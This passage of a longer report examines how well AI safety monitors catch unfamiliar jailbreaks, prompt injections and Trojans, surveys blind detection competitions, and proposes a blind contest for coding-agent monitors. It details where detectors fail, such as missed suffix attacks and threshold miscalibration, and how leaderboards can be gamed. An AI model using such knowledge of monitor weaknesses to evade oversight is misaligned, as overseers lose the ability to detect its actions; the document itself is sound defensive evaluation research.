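The benchmark gave one monitor an unfair advantage. A small model from Mistral scored about 97% in the first round, well ahead of the rest, but a modified Mistral model had written some of the test prompts. After another model paraphrased those prompts, the monitor's score fell to 94%, and no other monitor's score changed much. The monitor had probably recognised the style of a related model. Benchmarks that rely on generated attacks can contain this kind of clue without anybody noticing.

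Waibl and colleagues didn't test multi-turn conversations, agents or real traffic. A monitor that judges one text or account at a time can also miss misuse that shows up only across many texts or accounts. In a May 2026 experiment with simulated traffic, pooling weak signals across accounts caught distributed misuse about 30% earlier than standard monitoring did.

### How far scores fall on unfamiliar attacks

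Developers usually train a monitor on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest, so the test attacks are new but come from the same sources as the training attacks. A stricter method is to keep a whole dataset or attack family out of training and test the monitor on it.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared the two methods on 105,000 harmless and malicious prompts from 18 datasets. The monitor was a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations. Its AUROC was 0.996 with the usual split and 0.912 when Fomin left out each dataset in turn. This means that a malicious prompt scored below a harmless one in 8.8% of comparisons instead of 0.4%. Across four language models, the drop in AUROC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

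Part of the reason is that some datasets contain only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones. A classifier can do well on these by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, such as one made up of office emails. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the source of a prompt, and it was right 96.6% of the time. But accuracy also fell on datasets that mix both kinds of prompt, in one case by 25 points, so this isn't the whole explanation.

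Leaving an attack family out of training doesn't always make a detector worse at catching it. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for prompts that try to extract a model's hidden instructions. When trained on three attack families and tested on the fourth, the detector caught 99.98% of the attacks on average and raised no false alarms. But all four families have the same goal, so the fourth may have closely resembled the other three.

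In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the activations produced by ordinary harmful requests and tested it on twelve jailbreak families that were not in its training data. They set the thresholds using prompts from real users. The results were much worse for families that differed more from the training data. The table shows the mean over the twelve families for each language model the classifier monitored.

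| Monitored model | AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The 41.6% was the best result at a 1% false-alarm rate for any of the four activation-based or similar detectors in the comparison. The averages also obscure complete failures, such as the classifier catching no attacks at that rate from the SAA family, which adds a suffix to a harmful request. A far simpler detector that looks for improbable text caught every SAA attack on three of the four models, but less than 18% of attacks on average across the families.

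The threshold can matter as much as the detector. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, caught 11.4% of SAA attacks on Llama-2 at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. The data used for calibration can change the false-alarm rate by much more than those 2.2 percentage points. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5% false alarms on a curated set of harmless instructions, the rate on real users' prompts was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google's developers choose thresholds on one kind of harmless prompt and test them on another, such as coding prompts, which can expose this problem before deployment.

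*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) comes closer to the coding agent's situation because it tests detectors on the tool outputs that agents read. The attacks are prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in those outputs. To get reliable labels, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task twice in two simulated environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench, first without an attack and then with one planted in the data. Any output that changed between the two runs contains the attack. A third test set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code with hidden instructions. The table shows four of the fifteen detectors, with thresholds chosen separately for each test set to give 1% false alarms.

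| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

The fifteen detectors' rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 would mean the same order. Between the two agent environments, the correlation was 0.28, too weak to distinguish from chance. The test also favoured the detectors, because Liu chose each threshold on the same harmless data used for the test.

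False alarms were more consistent. At default thresholds, the detectors' false-alarm rankings on AgentDojo predicted their rankings on τ-bench fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. However, false-alarm rates on ordinary text didn't predict those on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2, for example, flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails and 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs.

An operator who picks a monitor from a leaderboard may get far more false alarms than its benchmark results suggest. In the comparison by Waibl and colleagues, PIGuard caught 92.1% of prompt injections with a 0.3% false alarm rate, better than any general-purpose model. But at its default threshold, it raised false alarms on 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs. If every alarm stopped the task, 59.8% of harmless tasks would fail.

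PIGuard scored high on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 BIPIA examples, though none with the attacks used in the test. The training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs was the best detector in both agent environments, although a search of its agent-related training data found none of the test attacks. Its developers had trained it on other instructions hidden in documents and tool outputs. For these detectors, the form of the input seems to have mattered more than whether the attack was new.

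An attack family can be in one detector's training data but not in another's. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes a test set of jailbreaks that differ from the training data of Meta's PromptGuard detector. It gives no scores for competing products because the set was tailored to PromptGuard. An evaluator has to know what each detector was trained on to hold out the same family from all of them. The developers of only two of Liu's fifteen detectors published enough to check this.

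### What happens when a family is missing from the benchmark

A labelled benchmark can show which of two monitors is better on the attack families it contains, if both run at the same false-alarm rate on the same data. If the benchmark marks when each attack begins, it can also show which monitor is faster and why, as in the comparison of logistic regression with the learned CUSUM. It can't measure the detection delay for a family it doesn't include. Leaving a family out of training helps only partly, because the evaluator still needs examples of it for the test.

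An experiment with MTK shows how much a benchmark result can depend on one attack family. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts that resemble SAA attacks and reset the threshold for 5% false alarms. On Llama-3, the share of SAA attacks caught rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the mean over the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and the mean for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. If the benchmark had contained only the other eleven families, the original version of MTK would have ranked above the modified one on Llama-3, although the original misses almost every SAA attack.

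## Blind competitions: what past ones did and found

In a blind competition, developers can't tune their detectors to the test attacks. The best-documented ones come from computer security and from physics, where researchers also search for signals that nobody can describe in advance.

### Old attacks and new ones

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran what were then the most comprehensive tests of intrusion detectors, with funding from DARPA. In the 1998 round, the organisers labelled every network connection, and participants had to identify the ones that belonged to attacks. The detectors did poorly on new attacks, so the laboratory designed the 1999 round mainly to measure and explain that weakness.

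*Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes the second round. The laboratory built a small network that imitated an Air Force base, with programs that simulated hundreds of users sending mail, browsing the web and logging in to remote machines. The organisers launched more than 200 instances of 58 attack types against it. Eight research groups entered 18 systems. The groups first received three weeks of training data, two without attacks and one with a few labelled attacks. Later they downloaded two weeks of unlabelled test data and returned a list of alerts, each with a time, a target machine and a confidence score.

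An alert counted as correct if it named the right machine and came during the attack, usually with a minute's leeway on either side. An alert at the end of a long attack therefore scored the same as one at the start. One entry scanned a computer's files only once a night, so its alerts would have come hours late in real use, but the organisers scored it like the others. A separate part of the programme tested systems in real time, with fewer attacks and hours of traffic instead of weeks.

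Almost all the systems reached their best detection rate at or below ten false alarms a day, so Lippmann and colleagues compared them at that limit. The best system in each attack category caught on average 72% of the old attacks, meaning those already used in 1998 and launched without disguise, and 19% of the new ones. These figures overstate what an operator with a single system would have achieved, because they take the best system for each category after the results were known. Even with no limit on false alarms, no system detected any instance of 10 of the 58 attack types.

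Some systems missed new attacks because they relied on signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks. Others missed slow network scans because their rules reacted only to fast ones. A lower threshold would have caught the slow scans but caused more false alarms. But no threshold could have prevented many of the misses, because the detector didn't read the part of the traffic where the attack was visible. Lippmann and colleagues point out that an evaluator can predict such misses without an experiment, by comparing the traces an attack leaves with the data a detector reads. The same check would work for a coding agent's monitor.

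The low false-alarm rates are less informative than the detection rates because traffic on the test network was light and steady, and participants had three weeks of similar data for tuning. Lippmann and colleagues warn that the rates may not hold at any real site, and later critics found the simulated traffic unrealistic.

### When late alarms cost money

Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran a competition for the US Navy that measured time to detection. *AI ATAC 1* (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Four vendors submitted machine-learning malware detectors, and the laboratory added two signature-based products as baselines. It also tested a network-based detector and a stand-alone algorithm, but left both out of the cost ranking because their timings weren't comparable.

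The vendors handed over finished tools, and the laboratory ran them on 100,000 files, half of them malicious. About 1,000 of the malicious files were programs nobody had seen before, and the rest were public. For each file, the laboratory started a fresh virtual machine with the tool installed, delivered the file, waited about 90 seconds, ran the file and waited about 90 seconds more. The 800,000 trials would have taken four and a half years if run one after another. The laboratory ran about 2,000 in parallel, so each tool took about 15 hours.

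The ranking used a version of Iannacone and Bridges' cost model. The damage from a malicious file stays close to zero until the file runs, climbs fastest a minute later and levels off at $1,000, the same as the cost of a miss. Reviewing an alarm costs $35, whether it is true or false, and cleaning up after a true one costs another $140. Neither cost applies if the alarm comes before the malicious file runs, on the assumption that the tool quarantines the file automatically. Bridges and colleagues scaled the results to a computer that receives 50,000 files a year, 1.16% of them malicious.

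| Tool | Malware caught | Median delay after delivery | Average cost of a caught file | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 2 | 64.9% | 4 s | $3 | $206,263 |
| Tool 3 | 50.6% | 1 s | $2 | $291,279 |
| Tool 2 | 46.8% | 0 s | $2 | $311,636 |
| Tool 1 | 44.8% | 33 s | $18 | $332,499 |
| Tool 4 | 45.8% | 55 s | $55 | $332,505 |
| Baseline 1 | 48.7% | 99 s | $209 | $357,422 |

The cost of a caught file can be calculated from the published averages if every missed file costs $1,000. Baseline 1 caught the third-largest share of malware but came last, apparently because it didn't start to analyse a file until the file ran. Its delay was only about 9 seconds from that moment, but the cost model in effect treated delivery as the start of the attack. Most of the $209 is staff time, since an alarm after the file runs costs $175 to handle. Damage in the first few seconds accounts for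 less of it.

Misses still matter far more than delay in this model. They account for over 80% of the cost of malware with Baseline 1 and over 95% with Tools 1 to 3 and Baseline 2. Timing changed the ranking only among tools that caught similar shares of the malware. Tool 4, for example, caught slightly more than Tool 1 and raised about a tenth as many false alarms, but its alarms came later and it used more computing power, so the two tools' total costs were almost identical.

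At least 99% of every ranked tool's alarms were correct, partly because half of the test files were malicious. Tool 1 flagged about 0.39% of harmless files. At that rate, it would raise 193 false alarms a year on the computer in the cost model, along with 260 true ones, so only 57% of its alarms would be correct. For Tool 4, about 94% would be correct.

The ranking also does not show how the tools did on new malware. The two signature-based baselines caught about 4% of the new programs, compared with 28–46% for the four submitted tools and about 60% for the network detector and the algorithm. On public malicious programs, all eight tools caught between 60% and 94%. Of the new programs, 23% got past all eight tools, so detectors that learn from examples narrowed the gap that DARPA had found but did not close it. As in 1999, some failures were gaps in coverage. Tool 1, for example, caught 79%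 of all malicious programs but none of the 3,977 malicious PDF files.

Baseline 2 was weak on new malware but still came first, because new files made up only 2% of the malicious files and counted the same as the rest. Bridges and colleagues calculate that if 1% of malware were new and each new file could do about $35,500 of damage, the machine-learning tools would begin to overtake both baselines. The winner therefore depends on how common and how harmful new attacks are, which the competition couldn't measure. The laboratory also didn't check that every malicious file ran properly or that every label was right. It cut the tools off from the internet, which some commercial detectors rely on.

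### Attackers who can see the alarms

DARPA's organisers and Oak Ridge supplied the attacks themselves, but for *StealthCup*, Kern, Steffan and colleagues (2025) invited outsiders to attack a test network and rewarded them for staying unnoticed. The 52 participants formed 12 teams, nine of them from professional security companies. Each team got its own copy of a simulated company with an office network and an industrial control system. The first objective was to create an administrator account in the office network, and the second was to put the simulated plant into an unsafe state.

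Four intrusion detectors in seven configurations monitored the teams without blocking anything. Each alert added penalty points based on its severity and the detector that raised it, because some products rate alerts as severe more readily than others. A critical alert added 500 points if it came from Suricata, an open-source network detector, and 50 if it came from Wazuh, also open source. The team with the lowest total won. Teams saw their alerts almost immediately and could reset both the network and their penalty. The first reset was free, and later ones multiplied the final penalty.

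Eight teams reached the first objective, but only one reached the second. That team won the overall prize even though it ranked last for stealth in the office network, so in this case the competition rewarded finishing the attack more than avoiding detection.

Of the 32 attack techniques that Kern and colleagues examined, 11 raised no alert in any configuration. When the organisers tested their own planned attacks before the event, the tuned versions of Wazuh and Suricata detected all of them. The two results count different things, so they can't be compared exactly. But the detectors did much worse against the participants, even though the participants exploited the same weaknesses that the organisers had built in. An evaluator who tests a monitor only with attacks of their own design could similarly overestimate how well it works.

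The 11 of 32 figure is also not a miss rate for ordinary intrusions. Teams could retry until they raised few alerts and had to describe only the final version, so the record contains more undetected techniques than a first attempt would. Also, an intrusion has many steps, and an alert at any one of them might be enough to reveal it.

StealthCup does not report detection delays. To measure them, the organisers would have needed software on the attackers' machines to log when each step happened, but they left it out because they feared it would discourage participants. Instead, they reconstructed the attacks from the teams' accounts and the network records.

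Kern and colleagues use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that they judged benign, so the rate depends on how many alerts the attackers caused. For the three teams they analysed, it ranged from 68% to 95% for Wazuh and from 0% to 14% for Suricata. One commercial product raised no benign alerts, and the other's rate was 22–33%. These rates don't predict false alarms in a real company, because the test network had no simulated users doing ordinary work. Two vendors of anomaly detectors declined to take part because their products need about 500 machines to learn what is normal, and each team's network had 13.

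### Rankings that changed on the secret data

Particle physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator at CERN, face an extreme version of the unknown-attack problem because they look for new particles without knowing what traces these would leave. *The Dark Machines Anomaly Score Challenge* (Aarrestad, van Beekveld and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 1,000 variants of 16 detection methods on simulated collisions. The detectors learned only from ordinary collisions, much as an operator might train a monitor on attack-free runs. The physicists first tested them on an open dataset with known signals, then ran a selection of them on a secret dataset whose signals the physicists did not know.

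They set thresholds that let through 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of ordinary collisions. At each threshold, they computed

improvement = share of signal kept / √(share of ordinary collisions kept).

A single odd collision proves nothing, so physicists look for more collisions than expected. The square root is there because the number of ordinary collisions fluctuates by about its square root. A detector that keeps 40% of the signal and 0.1% of ordinary collisions makes an excess stand out 0.4/√0.001 ≈ 12.6 times more clearly. An improvement below 1 means the detector makes the signal harder to find.

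The physicists chose 18 variants whose median improvement over the known signals was above 2, and added nine others for comparison. The table shows how some of the 18 did on the secret data.

| Method | Median, open data | Median, secret data |
|---|---|---|
| A: estimates how probable a collision is in ordinary physics | 15.0 | below 2 |
| A related estimate and a second detector, lower score counts | 10.0 | 2.3 |
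| The same pair, average score counts | 10.0 | 2.3 |
| The same pair, higher score counts | 6.3 | 19.0 |

The best method on the open data fell below the selection cut-off on the secret data, and the method that led there had tied for seventh on the open data. The methods in the last three rows use the same two detectors and differ only in how they combine the scores. Changing the combination rule made little difference on the open signals but changed the result eightfold on the secret ones, and picking the rule by its results on the open data would have meant picking the wrong one.

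The open data still helped to discard weak methods. Of the 14 best variants on the secret data, 13 came from the 18 that had passed the selection, although only eight of the 18 stayed above 2. Over-tuning may explain part of the decline. Two of the methods that did much worse on the secret data were the best of 96 and 384 tested variants respectively, so they may have suited the known signals by luck. The former leader had not gone through such a large search, and Aarrestad and colleagues could not explain its fall.

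Even the secret results are somewhat optimistic, because the score uses whichever of the three thresholds works best for each signal. A physicist looking for an unknown particle, or an operator expecting an unknown attack, has to choose the threshold in advance. At the strictest threshold, every method completely missed at least one known signal in at least one type of search.

### Test data that may contain no attack

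Participants who know that the test data contain an attack have a reason to report something. In *The LHC Olympics 2020*, Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues (2021) avoided this by telling participants that each of three "black boxes" might or might not contain a new particle. Each box held a million simulated collisions. For each one, teams reported how unlikely the data would be if there were no new particle, what the particle's properties were and how many collisions it had caused. They could practise on separate data with an example signal.

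| Box | What the organisers had hidden | Blind reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 834 collisions with a new particle similar to the practice one | 4 of 9 gave roughly the right mass |
| 2 | Nothing | 4 of 5 claimed a new particle |
| 3 | 3,200 collisions with a particle that decays in two ways | None of 5 found it |

Four of the five teams that reported on Box 2 claimed a particle that didn't exist, with masses from 4.2 to 5 teraelectronvolts (TeV), where the data are sparse. Five reports on one dataset can't establish a false-alarm rate, since even five independent trials would leave a range from about 28% to 99%. But they are the clearest warning in any of these competitions of how easily a team can mistake noise for a discovery when it has to choose its own threshold and doesn't know the answer.

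Before the organisers revealed the answers, one method indicated a particle at 4.2 TeV in Box 2. After the reveal, an updated version detected no signal there and a possible one in Box 1, which did contain a particle. The update may be an improvement, but a result obtained after the answers were known can't show that.

In Box 3, the organisers chose the numbers so that neither type of decay would stand out alone. Teams had to combine the two to find the particle, and none did. The Box 3 particle also differed from the practice example, whereas the Box 1 particle resembled it. That resemblance probably helped one of the four successful Box 1 entries, a classifier trained on the practice signal. Its developer found that it performed poorly on the black boxes as a whole.

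The organisers also varied the ordinary collisions from box to box, so that teams couldn't treat the practice data as an exact baseline. In Box 1, one of the changed settings produced an artificial bump, which a team reported as its discovery. This was a false alarm under the contest's rules, although the simulator had caused the bump.

Physicists who search for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as merging black holes, have run blind tests on real data. The LIGO and Virgo observatories agreed to let a few people secretly add fake signals during normal operation, without telling the search teams how many or when. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) describes a four-month exercise in which one fake signal fell in a period of strong ground vibration. A routine quality check discarded that period, so the signal was missing from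 the main list of events. The teams found it when they searched the discarded data, but the organisers had already revealed the answers, so the exercise no longer tested whether the teams would have followed it up.

The next run, in 2009 and 2010, contained another fake signal. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011), the organisers produced it by moving the detectors' mirrors as a real wave would. It therefore went through the same instruments, software and human review as a real signal. The teams detected it and named it the Big Dog, because it seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major. After removing it, they found no gravitational waves above the noise.

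The review *Gravitational Waves* (2012) reports that some features of the signal puzzled the analysts, partly because the fake had been made with slightly outdated software. Fake attacks in an AI system's live traffic could carry similar clues to their origin, as some generated prompts in BELLS-O probably did. The review also describes the effort of analysis and write-up as extreme. One injection that takes this much effort can show whether an organisation notices a signal and handles it properly, but estimating a miss rate would require many more. LIGO's fakes also imitated a known type of event, so they tested the search for an expected signal.

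### A blind competition on AI models

TrojAI applies the idea to AI models. The US intelligence research agency IARPA runs it with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A Trojan is a hidden behaviour that a model shows when it encounters a certain trigger. An attacker plants it by corrupting the model's training data. NIST's *Spotlight* (2023) gives the example of an image-recognition model that fails to detect an aircraft parked next to a red X. NIST plants Trojans in language models and other AI systems, and participants try to detect them. After each round, NIST evaluates how difficult the task was and adapts the next round. It has publicly released more than 14,000 models from the competition.

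A Trojan detector gives a single verdict on a whole model. A Trojan-detection contest can therefore count false alarms on clean models, but it cannot measure detection delay because the Trojan is present from the start. Among these competitions, only AI ATAC 1 scored both detection delay and false alarms, and it tested malware detectors. None measured how quickly a monitor catches an attack on a running AI system at a known false-alarm rate.

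## How to design a blind competition for AI monitors

Suppose an organiser wants to measure how quickly monitors catch unfamiliar attacks on a coding agent and how often they raise false alarms. The company in the running example lets the organiser record its agents, which take 100,000 actions a day in 2,000 runs. Other contests have tried most parts of such a competition. Some of the most useful precedents come from medicine, where organisers also score early warnings of rare events.

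### Who does what

The organiser writes the rules and records the agents. Attack authors devise the attacks, builders enter monitors, and an independent scorer keeps the test data and runs the entries. The attack authors should come from outside the organiser's team, because organisers who use only their own attacks can overestimate the monitors, as StealthCup showed. The scorer should have no stake in any entry, because they know the answers and settle disputes about labels.

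People who write the attacks shouldn't also enter monitors, because their inside knowledge would give them an unfair advantage in a blind test. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando et al., 2024) describes a contest in which teams first defended a secret hidden in a language model's instructions and then tried to extract other teams' secrets. Teams could play on both sides, and two won prizes on both. Many correctly guessed that rival defences would resemble their own.

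That contest finalised the defences before the attacks began, so attackers could adapt to each defence, and they broke every one at least once. To test monitors on unfamiliar attacks, the organiser should fix the attacks before anyone sees the monitors. Otherwise a monitor's result depends on how much effort the attackers spent on it. The attackers can then target the finished monitors in a separate round. Those results belong in their own table because they measure performance against attackers who have studied the monitor.

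### What builders see and what stays hidden

| Material | Who has it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days of attack-free runs | Builders | They need normal behaviour to set thresholds |
| Five example attack families with onsets marked | Builders | They need to know the data format and what counts as an attack |
| 20 new attack families | Scorer | The test is about unfamiliar attacks |
| Onset times | Scorer | A timer could otherwise score well |
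| Share of runs with attacks | Scorer | A builder could otherwise tune the number of alarms to match |
| Which weeks contain no attack | Scorer | A builder could otherwise switch the monitor off for those weeks |

Hiding the labels isn't enough if entrants can infer them from incidental features of the data. *Detection of Chagas disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Saghafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to detect this parasitic infection from heart recordings. In the original six databases, the share of infected patients ranged from 0% to 100%. A simple classifier could tell the databases apart, partly by interference from the power supply, so a program could have scored well by recognising which database a recording came from, as with Fomin's prompt datasets. To prevent this, the organisers gave every hidden database an infection rate of about 2% and randomly varied the noise, filters,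 sampling rates and file names.

A monitor could identify attack runs on a coding agent from their dates, machine names or length alone. The organiser should record attack runs on the same machines, tasks and dates as the attack-free runs, then train a simple classifier on those incidental features. If the classifier can pick out the attack runs, the data need more work.

The test should also include a codebase and a set of tools that builders have never seen. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, hour by hour. Builders had training data from two hospital systems, and the hidden test added a third. The entries ranked nearly the same in the two familiar systems (correlation 0.95), but those rankings were unrelated to the ranking in the third (−0.03 and 0.01). Rankings by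 AUROC, which ignores thresholds, carried over well (0.94 and 0.95). This suggests that the programs' thresholds failed in the third system more than their ability to tell patients with sepsis from those without it.

### Sealed programs that receive one action at a time

Builders submit each monitor as a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The scorer replays the recordings to the monitor one action at a time, and the monitor must return a suspicion score and an alarm decision before it receives the next action. If builders had the complete recordings, they could see that the token left the company at the end of a run and claim that their monitor had raised an alarm three actions earlier.

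On its sepsis competition page, PhysioNet asked for programs that use current and past information but not future information. A scorer can enforce that rule by feeding the data to each program step by step. *t-SS3* (2019) describes an early use of this method in the eRisk contests, where programs looked for signs of depression or anorexia in people's online posts. The organisers released each person's posts in ten chunks, and after each chunk a program could decide or wait. For AI monitors, the scorer should release one action at a time, because splitting a 50-action run into ten chunks would put five actions in each, as many as the whole detection delay in the token theft.

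Replaying recordings also gives every monitor identical data, which makes the comparison fairer. The drawback is that an alarm can't change what the agent does next, so the competition measures detection but not the response.

Before the container runs, the scorer removes hidden clues from the files, and the container has no internet access. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four agent benchmarks it used could leak solutions through code history left in the task files or through web search. In a monitoring test, a file's timestamp could reveal when someone planted the attack. Since many monitors rely on a large language model, the scorer can host a fixed set of models that every entry may call. A time limit of, say, two seconds per action keeps out monitors that would slow the agent too much.

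Builders also need a practice copy of the test software. In the sepsis contest, the organisers could score only 430 of the 853 official entries.

### How many quiet days the test needs

The scorer uses 26 weeks of recordings, 13 of which contain no attack. The other 13 contain 200 attack runs in total, with ten variants of each of the 20 new families. The scorer shuffles the weeks and restarts every monitor from its original state at the beginning of each one.

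The competition needs whole weeks without attacks because some monitors accumulate evidence for days. If such a monitor raises an alarm on Tuesday after an attack on Monday, the alarm may be a late detection or a false alarm. In a week without attacks, every alarm is false. Long periods also reveal monitors whose running total slowly rises. These monitors could pass thousands of separate 50-action runs and still raise a false alarm every few days in real use.

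If false alarms are independent and come at a constant rate of r a day, the chance of seeing none in T days is e^(−rT). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T.

To show that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm a month, the scorer therefore needs about 90 quiet days with no false alarms. The 13 quiet weeks provide 91 days. Any false alarm during the test increases the number of quiet days needed.

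| False alarms seen | Upper limit after 90 quiet days | Quiet days needed to show fewer than one a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 a month | 90 |
| 1 | 1.6 a month | 142 |
| 2 | 2.1 a month | 189 |
| 5 | 3.5 a month | 315 |

A 90-day test that allows no false alarms often fails good monitors. A monitor that averages one false alarm every 90 days is three times better than required, but it has only a 37% chance of passing. Its chance rises to 65% if the test lasts 189 days and allows two false alarms, and to 86% if the test lasts 315 days and allows five.

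The organiser can't replace 90 days of recording with one day of recording 90 times as many agents. The number of actions would be the same, but all the agents would share that day's software versions, outages and workload. If one bad software update can set off twenty false alarms at once, the formula applies to the number of such incidents.

Measuring a poor monitor's false alarm rate takes much less data. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.4% of actions, the share that auto mode wrongly blocked, would raise about 400 false alarms a day at this company, so one day of data would be enough to estimate its rate to within about 10%. The scorer can test every entry on one quiet week and run only the promising ones on the rest. The full 26 weeks contain 18.2 million actions. Checking them all at 0.19 seconds each, the speed of the fast classifier in BELLS-O, would take 40 days on one machine or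 about ten hours on a hundred.

### Why families count and variants don't

The 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate after n runs without an alarm, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), also applies to the share of attack families a monitor misses. A monitor that catches all of 20 randomly chosen families could still miss about 14% of the families that attackers might use.

| New families in the test | Upper limit on the share missed if the monitor catches all | If it misses one |
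|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |

The 200 attack runs are not independent, because a monitor that catches one variant of an attack will usually catch the others too. Treating them as independent would wrongly lower the upper limit from 14% to 1.5%. Attackers in Debenedetti and colleagues' contest often reused their ideas. They held 137,063 conversations with the defended models, but the opening messages began in only 6,402 different ways, judged by their first 20 characters. The 5,461 successful conversations had 408 different beginnings. Variants are still useful for measuring how much the delay varies within a family and whether small changes defeat the monitor. The organiser might count a family as caught if the monitor raises an alarm before the harm in at least eight of the ten variants.

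The organiser has to define what counts as an attack family before seeing any results, because splitting one family into five would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The organiser can check the definition by training a simple detector on each family and testing it on the others. If a detector catches nearly all the attacks in another family, the two families probably belong together.

The 14% figure is also valid only if future attack families resemble a random draw from the same source. If the organiser collects 60 families and draws 20 at random, the result applies to the other 40. It may not apply to attacks by criminals or a misbehaving AI system, which may differ from those written for the competition.

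With 20 families, monitors near the top will often be statistically tied. If one monitor catches five families that another misses, and misses none that the other catches, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided 6% of the time. Six such families would bring that figure below the usual 5% threshold. Even large tests can fail to separate the leaders. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) examined a prediction contest with 8,400 held-back test items and found that only two of the nine runners-up differed significantly from the top submission after correction for multiple comparisons. The organiser should publish such ties instead of naming a winner by a fraction of a point.

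### Who chooses the threshold

If builders fix their own thresholds before the test, the results show what a customer would get from the product, including any calibration mistakes. But the monitors then run at different false-alarm rates, so their detection delays aren't comparable.

Alternatively, the scorer can give every monitor the same false-alarm budget. Reyna and colleagues used a related method in the Chagas contest. They measured how many infected patients were among the 5% that each program rated most suspicious, because Brazil can give confirmatory blood tests to only a limited number of people. A runtime monitor has to decide about Monday's alarms before it has seen Friday's scores, so it can't rank all the scores first. The scorer therefore needs another 30 quiet days, separate from the test, to find the threshold at which each monitor raises one false alarm a day. With only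 30 false alarms, the true rate could easily be a third higher or lower, so the results should also include each monitor's false-alarm rate during the test.

The competition can use both methods in one replay, because each monitor returns a score as well as its own alarms. The common budget is better for ranking monitors, while the builder's own threshold is better for estimating how many false alarms operators should expect. Comparing the two results shows how much a monitor loses through poor calibration.

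The budget should reflect how many alarms people can review. According to Iannacone and Bridges, the DARPA organisers counted false alarms per day for this reason and considered a system with hundreds a day almost unusable. A budget also excludes monitors that flag everything. Debenedetti and colleagues needed a separate test to exclude such defences, because one that refused every request would have been unbreakable. They accepted only 44 of 72 submitted defences.

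### What a leaderboard gives away

Builders want feedback before the final test, but every score reveals something about the hidden data. Blum and Hardt show how a participant can exploit this without any skill. The participant submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each of these submissions agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, the combined answer should score about 61% on the leaderboard but would still be right 50% of the time on new data. Sealing the programs doesn't prevent this, because a monitor can turn the text of each run into a random-looking yes or no.

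The Ladder limits how much information a leaderboard leaks about its hidden labels. It reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.01 allows at most about 100 improvements, however many entries a participant submits. With k submissions and n hidden labels, the worst error grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3), compared with √(k/n) for an ordinary leaderboard. On 1,785 real submissions, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard, so honest participants lost little.

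*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a more general method called the reusable holdout. It compares a builder's result on the training data with the result on the hidden data. If the two are close, the builder learns only that they agree. If they differ, the builder receives the hidden-data result with random noise added. Organizers can then reuse the hidden data for a huge number of comparisons, as long as few of them show a difference.

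Both methods need many independent test cases. The quiet data can provide enough, but 20 attack families are too few. If ten useless monitors each caught a random half of the families, the best of them would catch about 13 by luck. The organiser should therefore give no feedback on the test families. Builders can practise on a separate set, with the Ladder applied to their false-alarm scores, and then nominate one monitor for a single final run. In the sepsis contest, each team had ten scored tries on part of the hidden data and one final run on all of it.

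A team can get around these limits by entering under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Reyna and colleagues noticed that apparently unrelated teams in the sepsis competition had identical scores, traced links between email addresses, team names and code repositories, and disqualified several teams.

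### Retiring old attacks and paying for new ones

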